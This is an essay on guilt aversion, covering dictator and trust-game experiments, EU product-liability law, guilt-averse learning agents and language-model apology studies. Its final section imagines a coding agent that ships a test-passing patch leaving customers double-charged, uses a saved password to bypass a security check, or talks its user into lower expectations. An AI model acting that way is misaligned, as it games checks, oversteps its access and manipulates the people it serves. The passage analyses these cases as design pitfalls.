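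Neither of them considers what the truster gave up by believing the promise. *Promise keeping and reliance damage* (Sengupta and Vanberg, 2022) gives the example of a man who persuades a friend to invest her savings in his pub and promises to work hard. She would otherwise have put the money into a share fund. If the fund has since soared, he may feel more strongly bound to keep his promise, although neither he nor his friend could have known that it would.

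In Sengupta and Vanberg's experiment, a coin toss set the truster's forgone payoff at €3 or €7 after she had decided to trust, and the trustee learned the result before he chose. The toss could not change what she expected from him, so neither simple guilt nor a fixed cost of breaking one's word predicts any effect. Sengupta and Vanberg find that the forgone payoff does affect promise-keeping. They also varied whether the truster would ever learn what she had missed, which should have made no difference if trustees minded the loss itself. The evidence suggests that they wanted to spare her the regret of finding out. For these trustees, the harm in a broken promise depends on what the truster gave up by trusting as well as on what she expected.

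## Which expectations carry weight, and whose?

In the formula for simple guilt, a let-down counts the same whether the other person had a good reason to expect more, such as a promise, or was just guessing or greedy. If θ is above 1, the agent should therefore give more whenever the other person expects more, up to the full amount available.

### Expectations above half the money

Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) tested this over the full range of expectations in *The limits of guilt*. They recruited 216 students in Innsbruck and made half of them dictators with €16 each. Recipients guessed the average gift in their session, and the closest guess won €12. Each dictator chose a gift for every possible guess from €0 to €16, on a menu like the one Khalmetski and colleagues used in Frankfurt.

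The average gift rose from about €2.60 when the recipient expected nothing to €3.75 when she expected €8, half the money (p < 0.01). That is about 15 cents for each extra euro expected, close to the small effects in Frankfurt and Los Angeles. Above €8, gifts fell as expectations rose, though this result is only borderline significant (p = 0.06). Over the whole range, the rise and fall cancel out, and the correlation between expectations and gifts is −0.01.

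Balafoutas and Fornwagner also reanalyzed the data from the Stockholm dictator game, in which Ellingsen and colleagues had found no correlation, and saw a similar pattern.

| Recipient's expectation, as a share of the money | Average gift, Stockholm | Average gift, Innsbruck |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Under 20% | 21% | 18% |
| 20% to just under 40% | 28% | 23% |
| 40% or more | 22% | 21% |

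The Stockholm groups are small, with only four pairs in the top row, so they provide little evidence on their own. But a curve that rises and then falls would help explain why several experiments found no relation.

The average curve conceals very different individuals.

| As the recipient's expectation rose, the dictator | Dictators |
|---|---|
| gave more | 19 (18%) |
| gave less | 22 (20%) |
| gave more up to a point, then less | 22 (20%) |
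| always gave the same positive amount | 7 (6%) |
| gave nothing, with at most one exception | 15 (14%) |
| showed no clear pattern | 23 (21%) |

In Khalmetski and colleagues' model, which mixes guilt-averse and surprise-seeking people, each person's gifts move only one way as expectations rise. The model therefore cannot account for the 22 dictators whose gifts changed direction. For half of them, the change came within a euro of €8, which is an equal split. For the other half it came earlier, between €3 and €6, so an equal split is a common limit but not a universal one.

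Balafoutas and Fornwagner suggest that dictators regard very high expectations as illegitimate and punish them, although they acknowledge that they cannot be sure of the motive. They apply the same idea to the two versions of the hidden-effort game. Trusters who entered revealed higher expectations when staying out paid $7 instead of $5, yet without messages, fewer trustees performed in the $7 version. In that version, a truster who enters is in effect asking the trustee to give up $4 so that she can gain $3 on average, compared with $5 in the other version, and he may think that is too much to ask. Reciprocity could also explain the fall, because her entry benefits the trustee less when he would otherwise have had $7.

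### What the recipient expects and what others give

A dictator who reads that his recipient expects €4 also learns something about what people usually give, because she may know. Danilov, Khalmetski and Sliwka (2021), in *Descriptive Norms and Guilt Aversion*, show in a model how this can lead an experimenter to mistake norm-following for guilt aversion. Suppose a dictator wants only to give what others give on average, and thinks this is equally likely to be €2 or €4, so he gives €3. If the recipient's guess of €4 makes him 70% sure of the higher figure, he gives €3.40, although he does not care what she expects. An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake, because a purely guilt-averse dictator responds to news about other people's gifts, which helps him estimate what his recipient expects.

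Danilov and colleagues therefore showed dictators both the average gift and the recipient's guess. In Cologne, 124 dictators divided €14 twice, first without any information and then with a new recipient. Before the second decision, they saw the average amount the other dictators in their session had given in the first round. All but three also saw the new recipient's guess, because she had agreed to share it. A dictator who knows the actual average learns little more about custom from one person's guess, so this design comes close to the experiment that could separate guilt from a flexible norm.

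| Change in the gift for each extra euro in | 121 dictators | The 64 whose recipients expected €0.86 to €4.82 |
|---|---|---|
| what others gave on average | 38 cents | 56 cents |
| what the recipient expected | 1 cent | 36 cents |

Every figure in the table except the 1 cent is statistically significant. The right-hand column covers expectations within the range of the averages that dictators saw. Recipients' guesses went as high as €13.85, but no session's average gift exceeded €4.82.

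Danilov and colleagues conclude that other people's behaviour has a stronger effect than expectations do. That holds for the full sample, but among the 64 dictators the difference between the two effects, 56 and 36 cents, is well within the margin of error. Other people's behaviour may also have had a stronger effect partly because no dictator saw an outrageous norm. Even so, the 36-cent effect of expectations is some of the better evidence for guilt aversion, because false consensus cannot explain it and custom can explain little of it.

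Danilov and colleagues also looked for the point at which higher expectations stop raising gifts. The clearest break came at the amount the dictator had given in the first round. Below that amount, an extra euro of expectation raised the gift by 29 cents, and above it an extra euro lowered the gift by 17 cents. A break at half the money was only weakly significant. A second experiment with 128 dictators found a weaker version of the same pattern. The rise was 13 cents, and the fall was 11 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is therefore fairly well established that very high expectations fail to raise gifts, but the evidence that they lower gifts is mixed.

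These dictators gave less when they learned that the recipient expected less than they had given before, but they did not give more when she expected more. Danilov and colleagues call this self-serving. It fits the theory poorly, because a guilt-averse person should respond in both directions. Some dictators may have used low expectations as an excuse to give less, rather than felt burdened by high ones.

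### Predictions, hopes and entitlements

The guesses in these experiments were predictions, but people also use "expect" for what they hope for and what they think they are due. Suppose a cleaner has worked ten hours at an agreed $20 an hour, so she is entitled to $200. Earlier employers have cheated her, so she predicts she will get $80. She hopes for $250, because some clients add a bonus. The table shows how an employer with a θ of 2 would act under each meaning.

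| Expectation in the formula | Amount | His guilt if he pays $80 | What he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she predicts | $80 | 0 | $80 |
| What she hopes for | $250 | 340 | $250 |
| What she is entitled to | $200 | 240 | $200 |

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula uses what the cleaner predicts she will be paid, not what she wants or deserves. Under the formula, this employer can therefore be highly sensitive to guilt, underpay her by $120 and feel no guilt. The more often people have cheated her, the less she expects, and the less the next employer has to pay to avoid guilt.

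Hope might still matter to people in practice. Nobody feels obliged to fulfil a prediction that the other person dreads, such as a dance partner's prediction that you will step on her feet. In a 2011 experiment at the Burgundy School of Business, each dictator had €10. The experimenters asked 47 dictators what they would give if the recipient *expected* various amounts. They chose "expected" over "guessed" because it suggests hope, and they did not pay recipients for accurate predictions. Another 45 dictators said what they would give depending on an irrelevant detail, the last digit of the recipient's student card.

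About 32% of dictators gave more as the recipient's expectation rose, but only 7% gave more as the card digit rose. Gifts rose with expectations up to half the money (a correlation of 0.20), but there was no reliable relation above half. The experimenters thought the hopeful wording had brought out the effect that Ellingsen and colleagues missed. But they did not run a version with the old wording, and the pattern was much the same in Innsbruck, even though recipients there were paid for accurate guesses. These experiments are stronger evidence for a limit on how much people may reasonably expect than for a special role for hope.

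### A floor and a ceiling

The cleaner's case suggests a repair, which is to put a floor under the expectation. Let p be what she predicts, r what she is entitled to and m what she gets. The employer's utility becomes

own payoff − θ × max(max(p, r) − m, 0).

If r is $200, an employer with a θ above 1 pays her $200 even if she predicts $80. People seem to have some minimum like this that they give even when the recipient expects less. Under simple guilt alone, a dictator gives nothing to a recipient who expects nothing, but in Innsbruck such recipients would have received about €2.60 on average. Altruism or a taste for surprising people could also explain those gifts.

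Danilov and colleagues give an example of a utility function with a different kind of floor. It has one penalty for falling short of what the recipient expects and another for falling short of what people usually give. The second penalty protects a recipient who expects too little, provided that most people treat others decently. If every employer in town pays cleaners $80 for ten hours, the usual pay is as low as what the cleaner expects, so the second penalty doesn't protect the cleaner.

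High expectations need a ceiling. In an earlier version of their article, Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2016) proposed one. Each dictator has a view, H, of the most that the recipient may legitimately expect. If she expects an amount α below H and he gives a smaller amount t, his utility is

own payoff − θ × (H − α) × (α − t)².

If α is H or more, the dictator feels no guilt and keeps everything. If α is below H, his best gift is α − 1/(2θ(H − α)), or zero if that is negative. With an H of €10 and a θ of 0.1, the formula becomes α − 5/(10 − α).

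| Recipient expects | He gives |
|---|---|
| €4 | €3.17 |
| €8 | €5.50 |
| €9 | €4.00 |
| €10 | €0 |

This model reproduces the rise and fall, but it oddly predicts that a recipient who expects exactly the most that the dictator considers legitimate gets nothing. It also fails to explain the dictators whose gifts fell as expectations rose. Balafoutas and Fornwagner attribute that pattern to dictators with a low H. But in the model a dictator gives nothing to a recipient who expects nothing, so his gifts cannot start above zero and fall from there, and a dictator with a low enough H never gives anything. The published article omits the model.

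A simpler ceiling would ignore any part of an expectation above H. Very high expectations would then have no extra effect, which fits the mixed evidence about as well. If a designer used both the floor r and this ceiling, the other person's beliefs would matter only between r and H. For the cleaner, that gap might be the bonus. An employer who has paid it every month has given her good reason to expect it, even if he does not owe it. Where r and H are equal, beliefs have no effect, and only the duty to pay what is due remains.

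The repair makes the theory harder to apply. An experimenter can measure p by asking the cleaner, and can pay her for an accurate answer, but has no comparable way to measure r. Determining r requires a separate account of what people owe each other, which guilt aversion does not provide. Leaving the judgement to the agent is risky because the agent gains by setting the limits low. The dictators in Cologne may have done this, as their responsiveness stopped at the amount they had already chosen to give.

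### How the law decides what people may expect

Courts also have to decide which expectations deserve protection. In common-law countries, promissory estoppel protects some people who relied on a promise that was not part of a contract. The American version, in section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, has three main conditions. The promiser should have foreseen that the other person would act on the promise, that person must have done so, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. Even then, a court may award less than the full promise, such as the other person's losses from relying on it.

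A recipient in a dictator game would have no such claim, however much she expected, because nobody promised her anything. In that respect the doctrine resembles conditional guilt aversion. A claimant must also have changed her plans because of the promise, like the friend who moves her savings out of a share fund and into a pub.

European product law protects people even if no one has promised them anything. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, so the test covers AI systems. According to the preamble, the standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not any particular person. Someone who has learned to expect dangerous faults therefore has the same protection as someone who trusted the product completely.

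The directive also limits what a manufacturer can achieve by lowering expectations. Courts consider a product's labelling and instructions, but according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A contract cannot exclude liability towards the injured person either. Courts must also take into account foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

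The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, but the 1985 directive covers only products released before 9 December, so neither would have covered products released on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, published in the Official Journal in May 2026, removes the gap by changing the date. Member states have until 9 December to bring their national laws into line.

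The directive is a narrow model for the floor r. It covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so an AI assistant that merely gives a disappointing answer is not defective under it. It also lists circumstances for a court to weigh in deciding what the public is entitled to expect, but gives no formula for doing so. Courts usually make that judgement after someone has been hurt, while a designer would have to make it in advance.

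### Whose expectations count

Under simple guilt, an agent responds only to the expectations of people whose payoff the agent can affect. The Lyon games cast doubt on this, because people in them also responded to a bystander's expectation.

The second Cologne experiment suggests the opposite. Danilov and colleagues replaced the average gift with the guess of an unrelated recipient, which each dictator saw next to his own recipient's guess. Both guesses are equally good evidence of custom, but only one comes from the person who will receive the money. When both guesses were between €0.86 and €4.82, an extra euro in his own recipient's guess raised the gift by 55 cents. An extra euro in the unrelated recipient's guess raised it by 31 cents, which is not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two effects is barely significant (p = 0.049) and is based on only 31 dictators.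 In the full sample, neither guess had a detectable effect.

The two results may be compatible, because the bystander in Lyon expected something of one particular person, whereas the stranger in Cologne had guessed what dictators give on average. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of bystander directly.

Danilov and colleagues cite a 2019 dictator game in which Morell found stronger guilt aversion between people who shared a group identity. If people's guilt sensitivity, θ, is higher towards members of their own group, they give less to outsiders who have the same expectations.

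Two-person experiments also cannot show whether guilty people would make amends at someone else's expense. If only the guilty person and the victim are present, any money for the victim has to come from the guilty person. *The Role of Guilt and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior* notes that people in this situation do make amends at their own expense, for example with money or gifts. In a series of experiments with others present, de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011), in *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, found that guilty people treated the person they had wronged better at the expense of those others, but not at their own expense. The result held across several ways of inducing guilt and several measures of behaviour.

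Simple guilt can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a manager is dividing a $30 bonus among herself and two colleagues, Bob and Cleo, and plans to give each person $10. Bob expects $15 because of something she told him, and her θ towards him is 2, so giving him the extra $5 would reduce her guilt by 10. Her θ towards Cleo is only 0.6.

| Where the extra $5 comes from | Cost to the manager |
|---|---|
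| Her own share | 5 |
| Cleo's share, if Cleo expects $10 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Cleo's share, if Cleo expects $6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

The manager takes the money from Cleo in either case, and her cost is lowest if Cleo has learned to expect little. Setting a minimum of $10 for Cleo's expectation would raise the cost in the bottom row from 0.6 to 3, which is still less than 5. The manager pays out of her own share only if her θ towards Cleo is also above 1. An AI assistant could likewise make up for a mistake to its user at other people's expense, unless its designers had given those people enough weight.

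The findings of de Hooge and colleagues do not test this calculation directly, because they concern people who already feel guilty towards a particular victim, while the formula describes people making choices to avoid guilt. Someone still deciding whom to disappoint may give Cleo more thought than someone trying to make it up to Bob.

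## Artificial agents that have been given guilt

A programmer can give an artificial agent guilt by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it lets somebody down. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn the most reward, so the penalty should teach it to meet expectations. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt, in which the agent estimates what its partner expects to earn and loses reward in proportion to how far the partner's earnings fall short.

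They tested it mainly in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch hares alone. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice and hunting hares is the cautious one.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40 each | Agent 0, partner 30 |
| Agent is cautious | Agent 30, partner 0 | 20 each |

With selfish players, joint cooperation and joint caution are both equilibria. Cooperating has the higher average payoff only if the partner cooperates with probability above 2/3, so learners who are unsure of each other tend to settle on caution.

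### How the agent estimates what its partner expects

The agent keeps two beliefs. The first, p, is the probability that its partner will cooperate. The second, q, is its estimate of how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. Economists would call p a first-order belief and q a second-order belief, although Nguyen and colleagues count from zero. The agent also has a confidence level, k, in its own ability to predict the partner. After each round it goes through four steps:

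1. It predicts what a selfish partner with the belief q would have done. In this game, it predicts cooperation if q is above 2/3.
2. It compares the prediction with what the partner did. If the prediction was right, k becomes (1 − λ)k + λ, and if it was wrong, k becomes (1 − λ)k, where λ is a learning rate.
3. If it predicted cooperation, p becomes (1 − k)p + k. If it predicted caution, p becomes (1 − k)p.
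4. If the agent itself cooperated, q becomes (1 − k)q + k. If not, q becomes (1 − k)q.

It then calculates the partner's expected payoff,

φ = 40pq + 30(1 − p)q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q),

and learns from the reward

own payoff − θ × max(φ − partner's payoff, 0).

This is the short formula for simple guilt, where φ is the expectation. Suppose p, q and k all start at 0.5 and λ is 0.2, so φ starts at 22.5. The table shows the agent's beliefs after one round.

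| What happened | p | q | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.3 | 0.7 | 27.3 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 0.2 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.3 | 0.3 | 19.7 |
| Both were cautious | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19.2 |

These rules have two odd consequences. In the top row, p falls although the partner has just cooperated, because step 3 moves p towards the agent's prediction and not towards what the partner did. The agent also measures let-down against its updated estimate of what the partner expects, whereas Battigalli and Dufwenberg use what the partner expected before play. In the third row, the partner ends up with nothing after expecting 22.5 by the agent's original estimate, but the agent counts a let-down of only 19.7 because it already assumes that the partner has come to expect less of it.

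### The low-expectation trap

Guilt leads to cooperation here only if it makes an agent abandon caution when its partner is cautious too. If the agent stays cautious, each gets 20. If it cooperates alone, it gets nothing and the partner gets 30. It therefore prefers to cooperate if

−θ × max(φ − 30, 0) > 20 − θ × max(φ − 20, 0).

When φ is above 20, this simplifies to θ > 20/(min(φ, 30) − 20). An agent whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating anyway, so if both agents pass this threshold, joint cooperation is the only equilibrium in which neither randomizes.

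| Partner's expected payoff, φ | Let-down under joint caution | θ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 0 | No value is enough |
| 21 | 1 | 20 |
| 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 35 | 15 | 2 |

When φ is 21, caution leaves the partner only 1 unit short, so the agent cooperates only if that unit matters more to it than losing 20. When φ is 35, cooperating alone reduces the partner's shortfall from 15 to 5, while the agent loses 20. The threshold is therefore 20/10, or 2, and it stays at 2 for any φ above 30.

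If the partner expects 20 or less, joint caution already gives it everything it expects, so the guilt term is zero however large θ is. Guilt therefore cannot move the agents out of joint caution once both have come to expect it. An altruist that valued each unit of its partner's payoff at more than two units of its own would cooperate whatever the partner expected.

Nguyen and colleagues derive the threshold by holding φ fixed, but in equilibrium φ has to be correct. Two players who are sure that both will be cautious expect 20 each, so joint caution remains an equilibrium for every θ. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's result on simultaneous moves implies the same. The threshold therefore applies to agents that expect more than joint caution would give them.

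In the example, a single round of joint caution lowers φ from 22.5 to 19.2, which is too low for guilt to motivate cooperation. The agents can escape joint caution because they sometimes try actions at random while learning. If one cooperates while the other stays cautious, the cooperator's φ rises to about 27.6, and any θ above 2.6 is enough for it to prefer cooperation. But φ rises this fast only because the agent assumes that one cooperative act has greatly improved its partner's opinion of it, and a real partner might need more convincing.

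### What the guilt-averse agents learned

In the matrix game with these payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues set θ at 200, which is enough whenever φ is above 20.1. A θ of 200 is hundreds of times the average that Attanasi and colleagues estimated for people in Lyon. After 500 steps, guilt-averse agents that updated q cooperated more than those that never did. The difference was clearest among agents that started with a low probability of cooperating. This fits the example above, since an agent with a fixed q cannot learn that its partner has come to expect more.

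A second experiment matched agents at random within groups for 5,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5 for joint cooperation, 2 for joint caution, and 4 and 1 when the players differed. These payoffs make cooperation easier, because a θ of 0.5 is enough once φ reaches 4. The experiment compared guilt-averse agents with "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to cooperate after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different ones. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of Pavlov agents, and one guilt-averse agent among a few Pavlov agents also raised the group's earnings. In larger groups, agents with the same beliefs but no guilt learned to cooperate much more slowly.

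In the third test, two agents moved around a grid of 16 squares to catch a stag or hares. Selfish agents did not learn to cooperate from any starting position. When the agents started near the stag, guilt aversion worked about as well as inequity aversion. When they started near the hares, guilt-averse agents learned faster than inequity-averse ones, and those that updated q learned fastest. Nguyen and colleagues also added guilt to an existing learning method in a larger game, in which agents could collect small treasures alone or attack a dangerous beast together. Guilt sped up cooperation in this game too, including in a team of four.

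The main limit of these experiments is that both agents receive information from the environment, after every round, about whether each of them followed a cooperative policy. In the matrix game, this just means they see each other's move. On the grid, a policy is a sequence of moves, and the experimenters' program classifies it. In the beast game, an agent counts as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once. Outside such a game, an agent would have to judge for itself whether its partner had been cooperative.

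The agents also knew exactly how much each outcome was worth to their partners, and they mostly played with copies of themselves. They calculated φ from the game's payoffs, and nobody compared these values with the expectations of an independent partner. Cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish players in a Stag Hunt, so guilt only has to lead the agents to choose it. In the hidden-effort game, selfish trustees shirk, so guilt would have to outweigh what they gain by shirking.

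### Later learning agents

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) relaxes the earlier assumption that agents know each other's payoffs. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the same model to what it sees happening to others. In two of three test games, agents that cared about others in this way did as well as agents that could see everyone's true rewards. The method suits agents with the same tastes, because each agent estimates what it would have enjoyed in the other's place. If their tastes differ, that estimate may be wrong. These agents respond to how well others are doing, not to what others expected.

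Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, used human data to set the strength of an artificial agent's guilt. Forty people in a brain scanner chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness during the task. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's bad result reduced participants' happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They used this estimate, 1.118, as the weight on the agent's guilt.

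| Weight on guilt | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39. The data are consistent with no guilt at all or with several times the estimated amount. The estimate is also in points on a happiness scale, while the agent's formula applies it to units of payoff. Mehta and Shah trained the agents only once for each weight, so the gap between the last two agents could be due to chance.

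This agent's guilt depends on how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average payoff, whatever the partner expected, so low expectations do not reduce it. But the agent counts only shortfalls, so it has the same bias towards safe options as simple guilt.

Other researchers have rewarded agents for matching predictions. In *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an agent loses more reward the further its behaviour is from what its neighbours would predict. It estimates their predictions with its own model of the world. This helped teams coordinate in several tasks, for example by dividing up a set of targets. But the penalty applies to every surprise, so even an agent that did better than its neighbours predicted would lose reward. The researchers also rewarded agents for being unpredictable to opponents.

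*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes rewarding agents for correctly predicting each other's beliefs. This reward encourages an agent to find out what its partner expects, but not to meet those expectations. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) works towards software that can verify psychological games automatically, but it involves no learning. Of all these systems, the 2020 agent is the closest to simple guilt.

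### Guilt that follows a wrong

A separate line of research models guilt as a reaction to wrongdoing and does not include beliefs about expectations. It builds on a 2009 design for military robots by Ronald Arkin and a colleague, in which a number representing guilt rises after each wrongful use of lethal force. Once the number reaches a set threshold, the robot can no longer use lethal force.

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2017), agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent's guilt rises by one each time it defects. Once guilt reaches a threshold, the agent can relieve it by apologising or punishing itself, which lowers its own payoff by γ without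 raising the victim's.

Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, that a game lasts ten rounds, and that γ is 2. A repenter defects in the first round, loses γ from its payoff through guilt, and cooperates from then on. A guiltless defector always defects. If repenters feel guilt after any defection, they go on cooperating with guiltless defectors, who exploit them. In a second version, a repenter feels guilt only if its partner cooperated or showed guilt for defecting, and otherwise it keeps defecting. The table gives average payoffs per round.

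| Pairing | Unchecked guilt | Checked guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Two repenters | 0.7 each | 0.7 each |
| Repenter meets guiltless defector | Repenter −1.1, defector 1.8 | 0 each |
| Two guiltless defectors | 0 each | 0 each |

Agents in the model imitate those who earn more. Without the check, a guiltless defector earns more than a repenter against either type of partner, so guilt dies out whatever the value of γ. Adding the check allows guilt to spread, because repenters then lose nothing to defectors and gain from meeting each other.

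The price of guilt also has to be right. If it is very low, some agents can afford to pay it after every defection without ever changing their behaviour. At a γ of 0.5, such an agent earns 1.3 per round from a repenter, who takes its payments for remorse and cooperates. If γ is above 9, two repenters lose more in the first round than they gain from the nine cooperative rounds that follow. With a cost of cooperation c, a benefit b and Ω rounds, Pereira and colleagues derive the condition

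c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c),

which here means between 1 and 9.

This condition compares repenters only with the two kinds of defector. When unconditional cooperators are also present, the range in which repenters are the most common type shrinks to roughly 1 to 1.5. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, explain that a higher γ is harmful because it lets unconditional cooperators, who lose no payoff to guilt, displace the repenters, and defectors then exploit the cooperators.

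Cimpeanu and colleagues also reduce an agent's payoff each time it checks whether others feel guilt. Agents that skip the check then do better than those that check, until guiltless defectors take over and make checking worthwhile again. With the payoffs above, checking can keep defectors from taking over only if each check reduces the payoff by less than about 0.64.

In the models described so far, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that guilt can survive even in agents that don't check whether others feel it, if agents interact only with their neighbours on a grid or in a network where a few agents have many contacts. Guilt-prone agents then form clusters and mostly meet each other, which protects them from defectors. The rule that agents must check for guilt in others therefore applies to populations where everyone mixes freely.

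*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) suggests that designers could include guilt in artificial agents to align their behaviour "with human expectations". The models support this only indirectly, because they contain no expectations. A repenter feels guilty about defecting even against a partner who expected nothing better, so it avoids the low-expectation trap. But a checking repenter can get stuck in another way, because it never feels guilty towards a partner who defects without remorse. The models also show which strategies would spread by imitation, whereas a developer can install a trait that would not spread. Other agents could still exploit that trait.

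### Apologies from language models

Language models apologise readily although nobody has given them a guilt term. In *From Apology to Action*, dated 18 November 2026, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues tested whether cooperation follows these apologies. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had supposedly ended. In the standard version, the players received 2 penalty points each if both had cooperated and 6 each if both had defected. If only one had defected, the defector received none and the other player 10. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. The copies then saw each other's answers and chose whether to cooperate in the next round.

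The study covers four models and 8,640 such encounters. In 8,160 of them, a model could apologise without giving anything up, and in most of these the models also received information about an earlier round. In the other 480, a model that apologised could offer to take over some of its partner's penalty points.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. When they had information about an earlier round, they apologised 95 and 97 percentage points more often, respectively, after being the only defector than after being the only cooperator. The difference was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.8. Mistral Large 3 apologised 11 points less often after being the only defector.

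The next table shows what happened after a model had apologised for being the only defector.

| Model | Free apology: model then cooperated | Free apology: partner then cooperated | Offered compensation | After an offer: model cooperated | After an offer: partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
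| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

Apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini were a good sign that they would cooperate, whether or not they offered compensation. Claude cooperated more often after a free apology than after no apology (73% against 41%). But when it could offer compensation, both copies of Claude cooperated in only 3 of the 14 cases with an offer, compared with 9 of the 16 without one. Mistral's apologies were the least reliable sign of cooperation. After both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised for free and 94% if it had not.

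After joint defection, Mistral also offered compensation in all 30 cases, averaging 2 points, but then defected again in 70% of them. This resembles the agents in the evolutionary model that take a penalty for their guilt without changing their behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved more like repenters.

The models chose whether to apologise and how much compensation to offer, so the study cannot show that the apologies or the compensation caused anyone to cooperate. Offering compensation was also a small sacrifice. It changed the penalties that the models saw before their next choice, but the experiment ended with that choice and the points had no further use. Some apparent insincerity may have been confusion, because the prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and both Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed cooperating by choosing Option A.

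Ufeoshi and colleagues did not measure what the partners expected, so the models' offers of compensation may have served some purpose other than making up for a let-down. When Gemini was the only defector, its offers averaged 5 points, the amount that turns penalties of 0 and 10 into 5 each. The explanation it generated in one of these cases was that it was "sharing the penalty equally", which sounds more like inequity aversion than guilt aversion.

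## What an expectation-based objective for an AI assistant would have to specify

In the games that researchers have used to train guilt-averse agents, the rules settle who is playing and what each outcome is worth. An assistant that works for people has no such rules, so its designer would have to settle these matters. On the pattern of simple guilt, the assistant would maximize

task value − θ × estimated let-down.

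Task value is what the designer would want the assistant to pursue anyway. This formula is built from the economists' models and does not describe any deployed system.

Suppose Maya, who runs an online shop, asks a coding agent at 9 a.m. to fix a bug in her payment page by 6 p.m. The page shows an error message and charges some customers twice. The agent can repair the cause, or it can write a patch that removes the message but leaves a few customers being charged twice. Both pass the automated tests. The designer measures task value as test results minus computing costs, so the patch scores higher because its computing costs are lower. In the table, θ is 1.

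| | Task value | Worth to Maya | Total if she expects 4 | Total if she expects 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8 | 4 | **8** | 2 |
| Repair | 5 | 10 | 5 | **5** |

If Maya expects a full repair, the patch leaves her 6 short, so the agent repairs the page if θ is above 0.5. If she expects only the patch, it writes the patch whatever θ is.

The let-down term helps here only because the task value doesn't account for double charges. If the tests had checked for them, the agent would have repaired the page without knowing anything about Maya's expectations.

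### Whose expectations, and about what

Maya's colleague Omar runs a monthly report from the payment records. The agent could finish sooner by changing the format of those records, but this would break the report. Omar has never heard of the agent, but he expects his report to run. If the formula includes only Maya's expectations, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking the report. If it also includes Omar's, the designer has to choose a second θ for him, and if that θ is low, the agent can still break his report to please Maya.

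The designer also has to decide what the expectations are about. In the economists' models, they are about payoffs, and Maya's payoff is a working page. An agent that considers only this result could use her saved password to get around a security check, because she would still get the page she expected.

Measuring effort instead would excuse the agent if the bug were in the bank's software, which it cannot change. But simple guilt already handles that case, because let-down that the agent cannot prevent does not affect its choice. If Maya judged the agent by effort, it would also have a reason to produce long records of its activity.

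Counting expectations about conduct would rule out using the stolen password. However, an agent that loses points for every departure from the expected method would also lose points for finding a two-line repair when Maya expected a day of rewriting. It seems better to measure let-down by results and to set fixed limits on conduct separately from the formula.

### When to measure the expectation

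Suppose that at 2 p.m. the agent tells Maya that the bug is harder than it looked, and she lowers her expectation from 10 to 4. The patch lets her down by 6 relative to what she expected at 9 a.m., but not at all relative to what she expects at 6 p.m. Measuring her expectation late therefore rewards the agent for persuading her to expect less.

Measuring expectations early can make the objective too rigid. If Maya decides at noon to replace the payment page, the agent should not spend the afternoon repairing the old one. The designer could start from her expectation at 9 a.m. and adjust it only for her own decisions and for events outside the agent's control. But then the agent would gain nothing by warning her early about a delay, even though the warning would help her.

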